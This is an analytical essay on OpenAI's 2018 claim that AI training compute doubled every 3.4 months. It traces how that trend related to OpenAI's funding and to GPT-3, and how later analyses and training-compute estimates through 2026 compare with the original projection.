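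In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote in an email published by OpenAI (2024) that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Researchers had recently learned to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle. On July 12 he predicted that deep learning hardware would get ten times faster each year for the next four to five years. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible and then increase spending on hardware exponentially. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

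Sutskever's forecast has the same growth rate as the one Brockman gave Congress and covers almost the same period. But Sutskever was writing about hardware speed, while training compute also grows when a laboratory buys more chips. Still, OpenAI's leaders expected some kind of tenfold annual growth ten months before the compute analysis appeared and three months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which made the trend much steeper.

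OpenAI soon began looking for money. On July 21, 2017, Brockman proposed that it become a for-profit research and hardware company starting in 2018. In August, an OpenAI program beat top players of the video game Dota 2 in one-on-one matches. A few weeks later, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, asked Microsoft for the computing to play the game in teams of five, which he valued at about $300 million at list prices, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all in on OpenAI now*. Brockman testified that OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in all of 2017, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026).

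OpenAI was already planning a commercial arm when it published the compute trend in May 2018, so the publication cannot have prompted those plans. An email quoted by GeekWire shows that Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had heard about them by March 7. Later that month Altman was working out an investment with a capped return, according to notes collected in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a LessWrong compilation.

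The unpublished analysis could have had some influence, because Amodei and Hernandez must have started work on it before May. But the emails give other reasons for the hurry, mainly Google's lead and the results in Dota. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI needed custom hardware and a massive data center, and that its credible path for software was self-play, in which programs improve by competing with each other. He was planning for larger systems like AlphaGo rather than a giant language model.

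OpenAI later wrote that in early 2017 it had begun calculating how much compute AGI might require, and had concluded that it needed billions of dollars a year. It published this account during its dispute with Musk, when the account helped to show that everyone had agreed early on about the need for money. Sutskever's emails support the general story, but a guess about the hardware needed for AGI is no evidence of how large a language model OpenAI would train in 2020.

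### The trend in the 2019 funding announcement

The clearest evidence that the trend affected a decision is the draft announcement of OpenAI LP that Altman sent Musk on March 6, 2019. OpenAI LP was a company that capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment. In the version of the draft in *OpenAI Email Archives*, the stated reason for growing faster than planned is the "exponential growth of compute investments in the field".

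The announcement, published five days later, omitted that reason. OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had "experienced firsthand" that the most dramatic AI systems use the most computational power, and that it would need to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI LP*, a copy of the announcement, preserves the original links from "computational power" to the 2018 compute analysis and from "experienced firsthand" to OpenAI's Dota program and GPT-2.

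In the draft, OpenAI has to spend more because everyone else is spending more. The argument in the published version is based on results, with the trend reduced to a supporting link. OpenAI's leaders probably believed both arguments. But they had been planning a for-profit company since the summer of 2017, so the announcement is better evidence that they found the trend useful for explaining the decision than that the trend led them to it.

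Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI had been at a disadvantage because many competing laboratories belonged to cloud computing companies and didn't pay market rates for server time. Altman said in October that Microsoft's money was cash rather than computing credits, and that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised". *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) also quotes Brockman saying that the two companies were building massive supercomputers together.

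Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI's early work* describes the doubts Microsoft's executives expressed about Altman's earlier request in an email thread that ran from August 2017 to January 2018. Scott testified in 2026 that most people at Microsoft were still very skeptical when it decided to invest. According to AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026), OpenAI had told Microsoft that its systems would become far more powerful with more data and computing.

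Scott, the technical chief of Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, had at first dismissed the work on games. In a 2019 email to Bill Gates and Satya Nadella, quoted by Fortune (2024), he explained that he started to take Google and OpenAI more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models "that we couldn't easily replicate". Results in language persuaded him that they had something Microsoft lacked. A chart of compute over time could have shown him only that others were using more compute.

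### The reasons in the GPT-3 paper

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, so the funding decisions mattered for the model, but they don't explain why OpenAI used the cluster for a language model with 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues gave their reasons for building such a large model in the introduction to the GPT-3 paper.

Brown and colleagues wanted a model that could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-2 had shown signs of this but was bad at it, answering only 4% of the questions correctly on one test of factual knowledge. They thought greater size might help. They listed the parameter counts of earlier models (100 million, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion) and noted that each increase had improved generated text or performance on other language tasks. They also cited the scaling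 law of Kaplan and colleagues, argued that learning from examples in the prompt might plausibly improve with size too, and trained GPT-3 to test this.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the GPT-3 paper, doesn't cite the 2018 compute trend, though it does cite OpenAI's later work on efficiency in a passage about how such models might come to need less compute. A chart of Go programs and image classifiers would have added nothing to the case for larger language models, because the paper already had a trend within language models. That trend, unlike the one from 2018, came with evidence of improving performance.

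That trend didn't predict GPT-3's size either. Growth from 100 million parameters in June 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020 is a doubling every 2.7 months. At that rate, the largest model would have had about 37 billion parameters in May 2020 and reached 175 billion around November. GPT-3 had 175 billion in May, nearly five times the projected size.

The compute trend may have played a part despite the missing citation. Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 analysis, was the last author of both the scaling-law paper and the GPT-3 paper. He had spent months estimating the compute used in other laboratories' training runs, so he knew how little GPT-2 had used. But the reasons he and his colleagues gave in writing in 2020 were about what larger language models could do.

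### What outsiders did with the trend

Outsiders mostly used the trend to argue about AGI or about the rising cost of research. The AI Index, Stanford's yearly collection of AI statistics, repeated OpenAI's doubling times in its 2019 report. This brought the trend to a wider audience but didn't independently confirm it. Brockman had told Congress that OpenAI was helping to develop the Index. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, disclosed in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) that he was on the Index's steering committee. He also co-wrote OpenAI's November 2019 addendum to the compute analysis.

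In the addendum, OpenAI suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI research because some of it was getting so expensive. Strubell and colleagues wanted publicly funded computing centers for much the same reason, and Schwartz and colleagues began their case for efficiency by citing the 300,000-fold increase. None of these proposals depends on the trend continuing, because if university researchers already can't afford the experiments, they have a problem whether or not compute keeps growing.

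People on LessWrong and similar sites discussed what the trend implied about when general AI would arrive. Carey's limits of 3.5 to 10 years and Brockman's five years were dated forecasts, but they concerned the largest training runs of any kind. Neither man gave a size or a date for a language model. Sharir and colleagues' remark about models with 100 billion parameters had no date. Someone could have multiplied GPT's compute by the 2018 growth rate and published the result, but the trend's best-known users were asking other questions.

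The closest things to dated forecasts about language were private. In July 2017, Sutskever wrote that there should be convincing chatbots within three years, though none that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI was making fast progress on language and hoped to generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot in the next year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 two months later, so he may already have seen early results. Both forecasts were about what language models would do and didn't mention compute or parameters.

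### When the forecaster pays for the outcome

If OpenAI was already planning to train a larger language model when it predicted that larger models would appear, it had better grounds for the prediction than outside observers did. But if its own model then made the prediction come true, that would tell us little about the wider demand for larger models.

OpenAI was in a similar position. In his testimony Brockman sounded like an observer, saying "I don't think we have much ability to change the timeline" and that OpenAI looked at the trends to see what would be possible and when. But OpenAI was also trying to raise money for very large training runs. Once it had the money, it could make a forecast of larger runs come true by carrying one out.

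Suppose someone thinks that a language model as large as GPT-3 is 90% likely by mid-2020 if the compute trend reflects lasting forces across the field, and 30% likely otherwise. When the model appears, the odds that the trend reflects such forces triple. If they also know that one laboratory has a billion dollars and has decided to build the model, they might raise the 30% to 80% and leave the 90% unchanged. The model's appearance then raises the odds by only about an eighth.

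GPT-3 is a poor example of a laboratory deliberately fulfilling a trend. It used less than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI's trend line implied, so if OpenAI had treated the trend as a target, it would have fallen far short.

OpenAI wasn't budgeting for the trend either. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Its nonprofit raised only about $135 million in donations in total. Sixfold annual growth, the minimum needed to keep up with the trend, would have taken OpenAI's computing bill from $30 million in 2017 to more than $1 billion in 2019. Musk replied nine days later that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough and that OpenAI needed billions a year immediately. In 2026 Brockman expected the bill to reach $50 billion that year, which would mean it had grown by a factor of only about 2.3 a year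 since 2017.

Controlling the budget also doesn't help much in predicting what AI systems will achieve. Sutskever knew more about OpenAI's plans than almost anyone, but the email in which he forecast convincing chatbots was far too optimistic about results. He expected that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing open theorem, and programs would consistently win programming competitions. None of these had happened by July 2020. Only the chatbot forecast had arguably come true, with Google's Meena and GPT-3.

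By the end of July 2019, the public knew that OpenAI had built GPT-2, wanted to spend billions on computing and had $1 billion from Microsoft. GPT-3's training run later cost an estimated $4.6 million, less than half a percent of that sum. The 2019 news gave outsiders a stronger reason to expect a very large training run from OpenAI than the 2018 trend did. It was less obvious what that run would be for. In October 2019, Altman cited Dota as an example of how far OpenAI had come.

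## Whether the trend broke between 2018 and 2022

GPT-3 set a record in May 2020, but it used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. Researchers disagreed about what this meant for OpenAI's trend. Three analyses, published between April 2021 and February 2022, drew on nearly the same data and gave different answers:

| Analysis | Answer | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
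| Lyzhov, April 2021 | The trend ended around May 2018 | More than two years since then |
| Lohn and Musser, January 2022 | The trend lasted until GPT-3 and will soon fail | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues, February 2022 | There were two trends | 5.7 months for ordinary systems, 9.9 for the largest |

### Lyzhov's count of doublings

Lyzhov added his own estimates for newer systems to OpenAI's chart. He found that compute in the largest training run had doubled about ten times from 2015 to 2018 but less than once in the next three years. He concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

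His estimates contain errors, such as the miscounted cores that doubled his figure for Meena, but they don't affect the result. His errors with Google's chips inflated the estimates for newer runs, and even so, none of those runs exceeded GPT-3. He also searched for larger runs and found none. Epoch AI has since compiled a much longer table, in which the first system to use more compute than GPT-3 is AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from August 2021, with about 20% more.

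Lyzhov also wrote that staying on the trend would take a run roughly 100 times larger than GPT-3, at a cost of $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. He had counted doublings from the last record, but he must have measured this shortfall from OpenAI's fitted line. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months from AlphaGo Zero onward, the record in April 2021 would have been about 9.7 million petaflop/s-days, or 2,700 times GPT-3. The fitted line stood at about 180,000 petaflop/s-days that month, or 50 times GPT-3, which is much closer to his figure.

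### Eight missing doublings

Lohn and Musser used the trend line throughout. They wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" from AlexNet to GPT-3, but a few pages later they put GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days and the line at 20,000. GPT-3 was therefore about two and a half doublings, or eight months, behind the line. That delay is easy to treat as minor because the whole period lasted nearly eight years.

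The two accounts are consistent because AlphaGo Zero was nearly six doublings above the trend line and GPT-3 was two and a half below it. At 3.4 months per doubling, compute should have doubled about nine times between the two systems, but it doubled once, which leaves a gap of eight doublings. About 70% of the slowdown that Lyzhov found therefore comes from AlphaGo Zero's position above the line, and the rest is a real shortfall against the line.

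Other pairs of record runs show how much depends on this one system:

| From | To | Increase | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | GPT-3 | 2 times | 32 months |
| Google's translation system (September 2016) | GPT-3 | 46 times | 8.0 months |
| ResNeXt-101 (May 2018) | GPT-3 | 36 times | 4.8 months |

The second row leaves out DeepMind's Go programs. The third uses Epoch AI's current estimates, which put AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, so an image classifier, ResNeXt-101, held the record when OpenAI published its post. On those estimates, the record doubled five times over the next two years, and there was no standstill of the kind Lyzhov described. But all three doubling times are longer than 3.4 months.

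### Two trends instead of one

Sevilla and colleagues thought both earlier analyses were wrong to fit one trend to two groups of systems. In their account, the training compute of ordinary systems doubled every 5.7 months from 2010 to 2022 (95% interval 4.3 to 9.0). Large companies began training a separate group of much bigger systems around September 2015, starting with an early version of AlphaGo. Compute in this group doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months (interval 7.7 to 17.1).

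This would explain why OpenAI found such fast growth. If the big systems appear only near the end of the period, their jump to a higher level looks like growth and steepens a single line fitted to both groups. This would also explain Lyzhov's result, since a comparison that begins after the jump covers only the slower growth within the upper group.

The weak point is how Sevilla and colleagues separated the groups. They first picked the large systems by eye and then set a threshold that reproduced their choice. A system counts as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems of about the same date. A cutoff like this could split a single continuous group in two, so it doesn't show that the large-scale systems are distinct. The paper lists 13 systems that could reasonably have gone on either side, including OpenAI's Dota program,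 and the large-scale group has only 16 to 20 members, depending on the calculation. The choice of threshold has little effect on the growth rate, though. Lowering it to 0.54 adds 12 systems and lengthens the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months.

Sevilla and colleagues' division of models into groups would be more convincing with evidence of a separate cause, and they offer spending as that cause. They cite costs of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These sums suggest that a few companies started paying far more than usual around 2016. But they also fall from one project to the next, which is odd for a group whose compute is supposed to be growing. Part of the fall comes from unreliable estimates. The Register (2019) put AlphaStar's cost at $3.2 million, about a quarter of their figure.

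They also tested a simpler possibility, that a single trend slowed. With all systems together, compute doubled every 3.7 months up to AlphaZero in December 2017 and every 4.5 months after that. The intervals around these estimates overlap so much that the rate may not have changed. However, the doubling time for the whole period is 5.7 months, longer than in either part, because the second trend line starts at about one-twentieth of the compute where the first one ends. The break in their data is mostly this drop in level at the end of 2017, just after the Go programs, which can't be seen by comparing slopes.

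For record training runs from 2016 on, Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 7.5 months, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. With those two programs included, the doubling time is 8.5 months in their table and a year in their text. They preferred the two-trend account but said they were "not confident" in the distinction. The safer conclusion is that record compute kept growing after 2017, doubling about half as often as OpenAI had found, or less.

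### How much compute AlphaStar used

For a while in 2019, an estimate of one system's training compute made OpenAI's trend seem to be on schedule. In January, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) introduced a program that had beaten a top professional at StarCraft II. DeepMind trained a "league" of agents, separate versions of the program that learned by playing each other. The only hardware details DeepMind gave were that the league ran for 14 days, "using 16 TPUs for each agent". A chart in the post showed agents numbered up to 600.

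A forum author took 600 agents as the league's size at the end and used the TPUs' full rated speed. Because the league had grown over time, the author halved the final total to get a typical speed for the 14 days:

600 agents × 14 days × 16 TPUs × 420 trillion operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about 28,000 petaflop/s-days, or 15 times AlphaGo Zero's compute. An increase of that size over 15 months means a doubling every 3.9 months. If this figure were right, GPT-3 would not have set a record for training compute.

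The calculation assumes that agents kept training after they joined the league, so that all 600 were training at once by the end. Lyzhov took DeepMind's sentence to mean that the agents trained one after another. DeepMind said it froze the existing competitors each time it branched off new ones, which partly supports him. But taken literally, his reading gives each agent only 34 minutes of training, and DeepMind reported that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. The agents would have had to play about three million times faster than real time, unless the 200 years include experience inherited from earlier agents. Most likely, groups of agents trained side by side, and the total was far below 2.4 × 10^24.

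Lyzhov's own estimate is for a later version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in a journal article that October. The article gives clearer numbers: 12 agents, each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. At 33% utilization, he calculated 2 × 10^23 FLOP, close to the figure for AlphaGo Zero. A commenter then pointed out that he had used the speed of a four-chip device for each single chip.

| Estimate | Agents | Days | TPUs per agent | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
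|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum author, January version | 600 by the end | 14 | 16 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 28,000 |
| Lyzhov, October version | 12 | 44 | 32 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 2,300 |
| The same, counting single chips | 12 | 44 | 32 | 6 × 10^22 | 690 |
| Epoch AI's current table | – | – | – | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1,300 |

The Register also assumed that each of the 384 TPUs was a device with eight cores, priced at $8 an hour. If they were single chips, its $3.2 million estimate falls to about $0.8 million.

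The highest estimate of AlphaStar's training compute is 40 times the lowest, far outside the factor of two or three that OpenAI had aimed for. An error that large matters more for a system that may have set a compute record than for an ordinary one, because it can change whether the trend appears to have continued. On any of the three lower estimates, AlphaStar used less compute than AlphaGo Zero or roughly the same amount, so it does not support a 3.4-month doubling time.

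### Lohn and Musser's projection to 2026

Lohn and Musser thought the trend had lasted until GPT-3, but they expected it to end within two or three years at the latest and thought it might have ended already. In most of their brief, they work out what would happen if it continued.

They began with the price of one petaflop/s-day. A Google TPU device running at its full rated speed needs 57 hours to do that much computing, which costs about $450. GPT-3 would then have cost $1.65 million, and a run on the line in May 2020 $9.4 million. By the end of 2021 the line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days:

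1 million petaflop/s-days × $450 ≈ $450 million

No chip runs at its full rated speed, and Lohn and Musser acknowledged that $4.6 million was probably a better estimate for GPT-3. Scaling up the $450 million in the same proportion gives about $1.25 billion. They deliberately kept the low prices to avoid being accused of exaggerating.

At $450 million, a training run would still have been cheap compared with some scientific projects. If the cost kept doubling every 3.4 months, a run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, an American fusion laboratory, by October 2022 ($3.5 billion) and as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 ($13.25 billion). In October 2024 it would cost more than a year of the Apollo program, scaled to the size of today's economy (about $450 billion). In June 2026 it would cost more than the GDP of the United States.

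Cheaper chips barely change these dates. Because compute doubles every 3.4 months, halving the price of computation pays for only 3.4 more months of growth. Even a tenfold fall in price, which would take several years at any of the rates they considered, buys less than a year. If the amount of compute per dollar doubles every 24 months, the growth in cost is:

1/3.4 − 1/24 ≈ 0.25 doublings a month, or one every 4.0 months

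| Compute per dollar doubles | Cost of a run doubles every | Cost passes US GDP in |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.4 months | June 2026 |
| Every 4 years | 3.7 months | November 2026 |
| Every 2 years | 4.0 months | May 2027 |
| Every year | 4.7 months | About 2028 |

Lohn and Musser calculated the first three dates, but for the last row they said only that it would happen by the end of the decade. They had reason to doubt even a two-year doubling. Amazon had not lowered its GPU rental prices since 2017, and Nvidia's 2020 A100 chip gave only 5% more standard-precision operations per dollar than its predecessor. Training had still become two to three times faster, mainly because newer chips could work with less precise numbers, but they expected that source of savings to run out.

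They also compared the trend line with the supply of chips. From Nvidia's sales, they estimated that data centers received 35 million AI chips a year. By December 2025, one training run on the line would need every chip in every data center for three years. They admitted that 35 million is almost certainly too high. It assumes that data centers receive 37% of Nvidia's chips because they bring in 37% of its revenue, but data-center chips cost more than gaming chips. If the real number were a tenth as large, the date would be only 11 months earlier. The trend grows so fast that neither errors in the estimate nor differences in prices change these dates much.

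This shows convincingly that compute could not go on doubling every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser also concluded that future progress would depend more on better algorithms and specialized applications than on scaling up, and they advised governments to put more emphasis on training skilled researchers. Their conclusion about progress needs more support than the projection provides, because compute could grow much more slowly than 11.5 times a year and still grow enormously. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would cost a little over $2 billion and occupy 83,000 GPUs for a year, about 0.2% of their figure for the yearly supply.

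### Why the record grew more slowly

The best explanation for the timing is that researchers used up a backlog of available chips. In 2012 they trained on very few of the chips available, so they could increase compute quickly just by using more. This fits OpenAI's description of the eras, in which large runs used more and more GPUs. AlexNet used two GPUs and GPT-3 used 10,000, a 5,000-fold increase. Repeating that increase would take 50 million GPUs, more than a year's supply even on Lohn and Musser's generous estimate.

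Epoch AI dates the slowdown to about 2018. It suggests that small clusters were enough for training runs of up to about 10^22 FLOP, or 116 petaflop/s-days, and that larger runs needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, which also leaves out AlphaGo Zero. That system passed 10^22 FLOP in 2017 if the compute for its simulated games is included.

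Sevilla and colleagues suggest four other causes, one of which is the difficulty of building and running such clusters. Lohn and Musser give the example of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. Each copy of the model filled 280 GPUs. The developers divided its layers among 35 servers, and the eight GPUs in each server shared the work of that server's layers. (Lohn and Musser write that eight copies ran at once on 4,480 GPUs, but that many GPUs would hold 16.) Mistakes are also expensive at this scale. OpenAI found after training GPT-3 that a bug had left some test questions in the training text, and it couldn't afford to train the model again. These examples show that the engineering was hard, but not how many months of delay it caused.

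Sevilla and colleagues also propose budget caps as an explanation. They mention reports that Microsoft gave OpenAI $500 million in cloud credits, about what one training run on the trend line would have cost at the end of 2021. But a fixed cap can't explain the years before GPT-3, when laboratories were spending less than DeepMind had apparently spent on AlphaGo Zero. Budgets for the largest runs kept rising, but too slowly to follow the 2018 trend, which required sixfold to ninefold growth a year. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. With the price declines that Carey assumed, that growth in spending pays for a doubling of compute every 5.7 to 7.8 months, which is close to the doubling time for record training runs in several of the comparisons above.

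The global chip shortage began in 2020, too late to explain why no training run used more compute than AlphaGo Zero in 2018 or 2019. It may have contributed to the pause after GPT-3. In 2021, some GPUs sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price, and an analyst reported that users were waiting in line for chips that had once sat idle. But even a threefold price increase would offset only about five months of compute growth at the 2018 rate.

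Laboratories may also have trained larger models without saying so. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that runs on AlphaGo Zero's scale might already be happening inside commercial products. Microsoft and Nvidia did announce Megatron-Turing NLG, but they reported the size of their cluster without saying how long they had used it, so Lohn and Musser could not calculate the model's compute. For the trend to have continued, however, an undisclosed run would have had to use about 50 times as much compute as GPT-3 by spring 2021, and no run from that period since disclosed in Epoch AI's table comes close.

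### When the failure became visible

A projection from AlphaGo Zero implied that the largest training run would be 11.5 times larger by October 2018, but no such run had appeared by then. This was weak evidence that the trend had broken, because it covered only one year and AlphaGo Zero had used an unusually large amount of compute. A few months later, an inflated estimate of AlphaStar's training compute seemed to fill the gap.

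Against the fitted line, the failure took longer to show, because AlphaGo Zero stayed above the line until May 2019:

| Date | Fitted line, petaflop/s-days | Largest known run | Line divided by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 1,900 | 1,860 | 1 |
| November 2019 | 5,500 | 1,860 | 3 |
| May 2020, with GPT-3 | 20,000 | 3,640 | 5.5 |
| December 2020 | 85,000 | 3,640 | 23 |
| April 2021 | 180,000 | 3,640 | 49 |
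| December 2021 | 1 million | 12,000 to 23,000 | 43 to 86 |

The range in the last row comes from another doubtful estimate. Epoch AI lists Google's FLAN 137B at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 23,000 petaflop/s-days. But Google made FLAN by training its LaMDA language model further, and the same table lists LaMDA at only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Without FLAN, the record is about 12,000 petaflop/s-days, for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan.

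An attentive observer could have begun to doubt the trend in November 2019. The shortfall reached a factor of three that month, the limit of OpenAI's stated accuracy, and DeepMind's article had just removed the best reason to think that AlphaStar had continued the trend. OpenAI repeated the 3.4-month doubling time in its addendum the same month and described the fast era as running "from 2012 to now". But all the new data in the addendum came from before 2012, so they were no evidence that the trend had continued past 2018.

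GPT-3 briefly narrowed the gap between OpenAI's trend line and the largest known training run. By the end of 2020, the line was at 23 times the compute of the largest known run, too large a difference for errors in the estimates to explain. A reader with OpenAI's chart and the GPT-3 paper could have known then that the 3.4-month doubling time no longer held. Lyzhov said so about four months later. Lohn and Musser described the trend as "more or less uninterrupted" a year after the evidence was clear, though their sentence covers only the period up to GPT-3. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers a later report from the center, describes steep growth for most of the 2010s and slower growth since.

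The trend would have held at a slower rate within the range that the original data allowed. Extending the fitted line from October 2017 at one doubling every 6.2 months, the slow end of the refit's 95% interval, gives about 10,000 petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. The actual record was slightly higher.

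## How the projections compare with growth up to 2026

Training compute kept growing after 2021. Epoch AI's 2026 summary of its research lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though a newer model has probably passed it. In October 2026 the New York Times estimated how many operations it took to train each generation of OpenAI's GPT models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, repeats its figures of 1.8 × 10^19 for the first GPT and just under 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra.

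The next table sets four of these runs against OpenAI's fitted line from 2018, extended at one doubling every 3.4 months:

| Model | Date | Training compute, FLOP | Line reached this level in | Delay | Line divided by run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.15 × 10^23 | September 2019 | 8 months | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | May 2021 | 22 months | 90 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | September 2022 | 34 months | 1,100 |
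| GPT-6 Astra | By October 2026 | Just under 10^27 | December 2022 | 46 months | 11,000 |

The line is now too high by a factor of 11,000, but training compute reached the level the line projected for the end of 2022 less than four years after that date.

The slower version of the line, with one doubling every 6.2 months, is much more accurate. It projects 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP for October 2026, a little over half of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Its underestimate is larger in between, with less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute projected for March 2023. But nobody in 2018 had a good reason to pick such a slow rate.

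From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew 4.2 times a year. It then only doubled in the 15 months to October 2026, which looks like the pause after AlphaGo Zero. Errors in the estimates could explain much of this. Epoch AI based its figures for Grok 4 largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, and it also estimates that the run took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. To perform 5 × 10^26 operations in that time, the chips must have averaged 57% of their rated speed for 16-bit numbers. With the 33% that OpenAI assumed in 2018, Grok 4's total would be 2.9 × 10^26, and the next step up would be 3.5-fold instead of twofold. (The higher figure is easier to believe if xAI used a faster, less precise number format.)

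Parekh puts the growth in compute from GPT to GPT-6 Astra at fifty million times in eight years. On the same figures, compute grew about 17,500-fold in the two years to GPT-3 but only 3,200-fold in the six years after it. The Times' number for the first GPT is less than a quarter of OpenAI's estimate, and using OpenAI's estimate would lower the total growth to about 12 million times.

### How much growth slowed

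In 2024 Epoch AI fitted trend lines to a far larger set of models than OpenAI had used. Compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 4.9 to 5.7. A single rate fits these models badly, so Epoch AI preferred a trend in which growth slows to a factor of 4.2 a year (3.6 to 4.9) around 2018. The 80% interval for the date of the change runs from October 2016 to August 2019, so the slowdown may have begun before OpenAI published its trend.

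This fit leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Including them lowers the recent growth rate to 3.3 times a year, because the fitted line has to stay unbroken where its slope changes. Two very high points just before the bend pull the bend upward, and the second part of the line must then rise more gently to meet the later models. Epoch AI's appendix also has versions in which the line can jump at the break:

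| Growth per year after the break | Slope changes, no jump | Jump allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two Go programs | 4.2 times | 4.8 times |
| With them | 3.3 times | 4.4 times |

The Go programs affect the fitted trend much less if the line is allowed to jump. In its text, Epoch AI calls the version with growth of 3.3 times a year the best fit to the data that include these programs. In its appendix, however, the version with a jump scores better on the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra adjustable numbers. The choice matters for a forecast because five years of growth at 3.3 times a year multiplies compute by about 390, while growth at 4.8 times a year multiplies it by about 2,500.

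Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, gives the latest figure, which is slightly higher. Growth for frontier language models since 2020 is 5 times a year (90% interval 4 to 6), or about 10,000-fold among the five largest. The record grew more slowly, by 3.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, partly because GPT-3 was well ahead of other language models when it appeared. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, so the rate of 5 times a year is better evidence about the first half of the decade than about 2026.

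### Projecting from GPT-3

Epoch AI also tested whether its growth rates could have predicted the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3, it projected 10^25 FLOP for March 2023 and 4 × 10^25 for December 2023 if compute grew fourfold each year. With fivefold growth, the projections were 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Its estimates for the models released in those months, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, are 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25.

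The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Epoch AI had fitted the rates to data that already included both models. A fairer test uses its rates for models released by June 2020, 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Below are projections at these two rates, together with OpenAI's rate and the 2.3 times a year that Sevilla and colleagues found in early 2022 for the largest systems:

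| Growth per year from GPT-3 | March 2023 | December 2023 | July 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 3.2 times | 8 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 |
| 6.9 times | 7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^27 | 7 × 10^28 |
| 11.5 times (OpenAI, 2018) | 3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 8 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^30 |
| Estimated compute | 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 5 × 10^25 (Gemini Ultra) | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 10^27 (GPT-6 Astra) |

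Projections from the two rates from before GPT-3 bracket the training compute of all four models. They are not very precise, differing by a factor of nine for GPT-4 and by more than 100 for October 2026. The actual runs lie nearer the lower projection, so a forecaster who reasonably assumed that the largest models would keep growing at their faster rate would have projected too much compute. The projection from OpenAI's rate was already about 15 times too high for GPT-4.

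The slow trend for large systems was also wrong, but it was too low. GPT-4, released a year after the trend was published, used six times the training compute that the trend would have projected from GPT-3.

A projection from the first GPT at OpenAI's original growth rate was 35 times too low for GPT-3. By March 2023 it had risen to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, within a factor of about two of GPT-4, and by July 2025 it was more than five times too high for Grok 4. It was close for GPT-4 because the low starting point and the excessive growth rate happened to cancel out around that time. Epoch AI found a similar coincidence in OpenAI's flagship GPT models, whose compute grew 10.9 times a year, almost the 2018 rate. That estimate covers only five models, and its 90% interval runs from 4 to 63 times a year.

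### Brockman's five years

Brockman's spoken forecast to Congress, if counted from AlphaGo Zero, implied 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP by June 2023. That was roughly 1,200 times GPT-4's training compute, or 1,600 times with OpenAI's corrected doubling time of 3.4 months. The fitted line's value for June 2018 was much lower than AlphaGo Zero's compute, but starting from it still gives more than 150 times GPT-4's compute.

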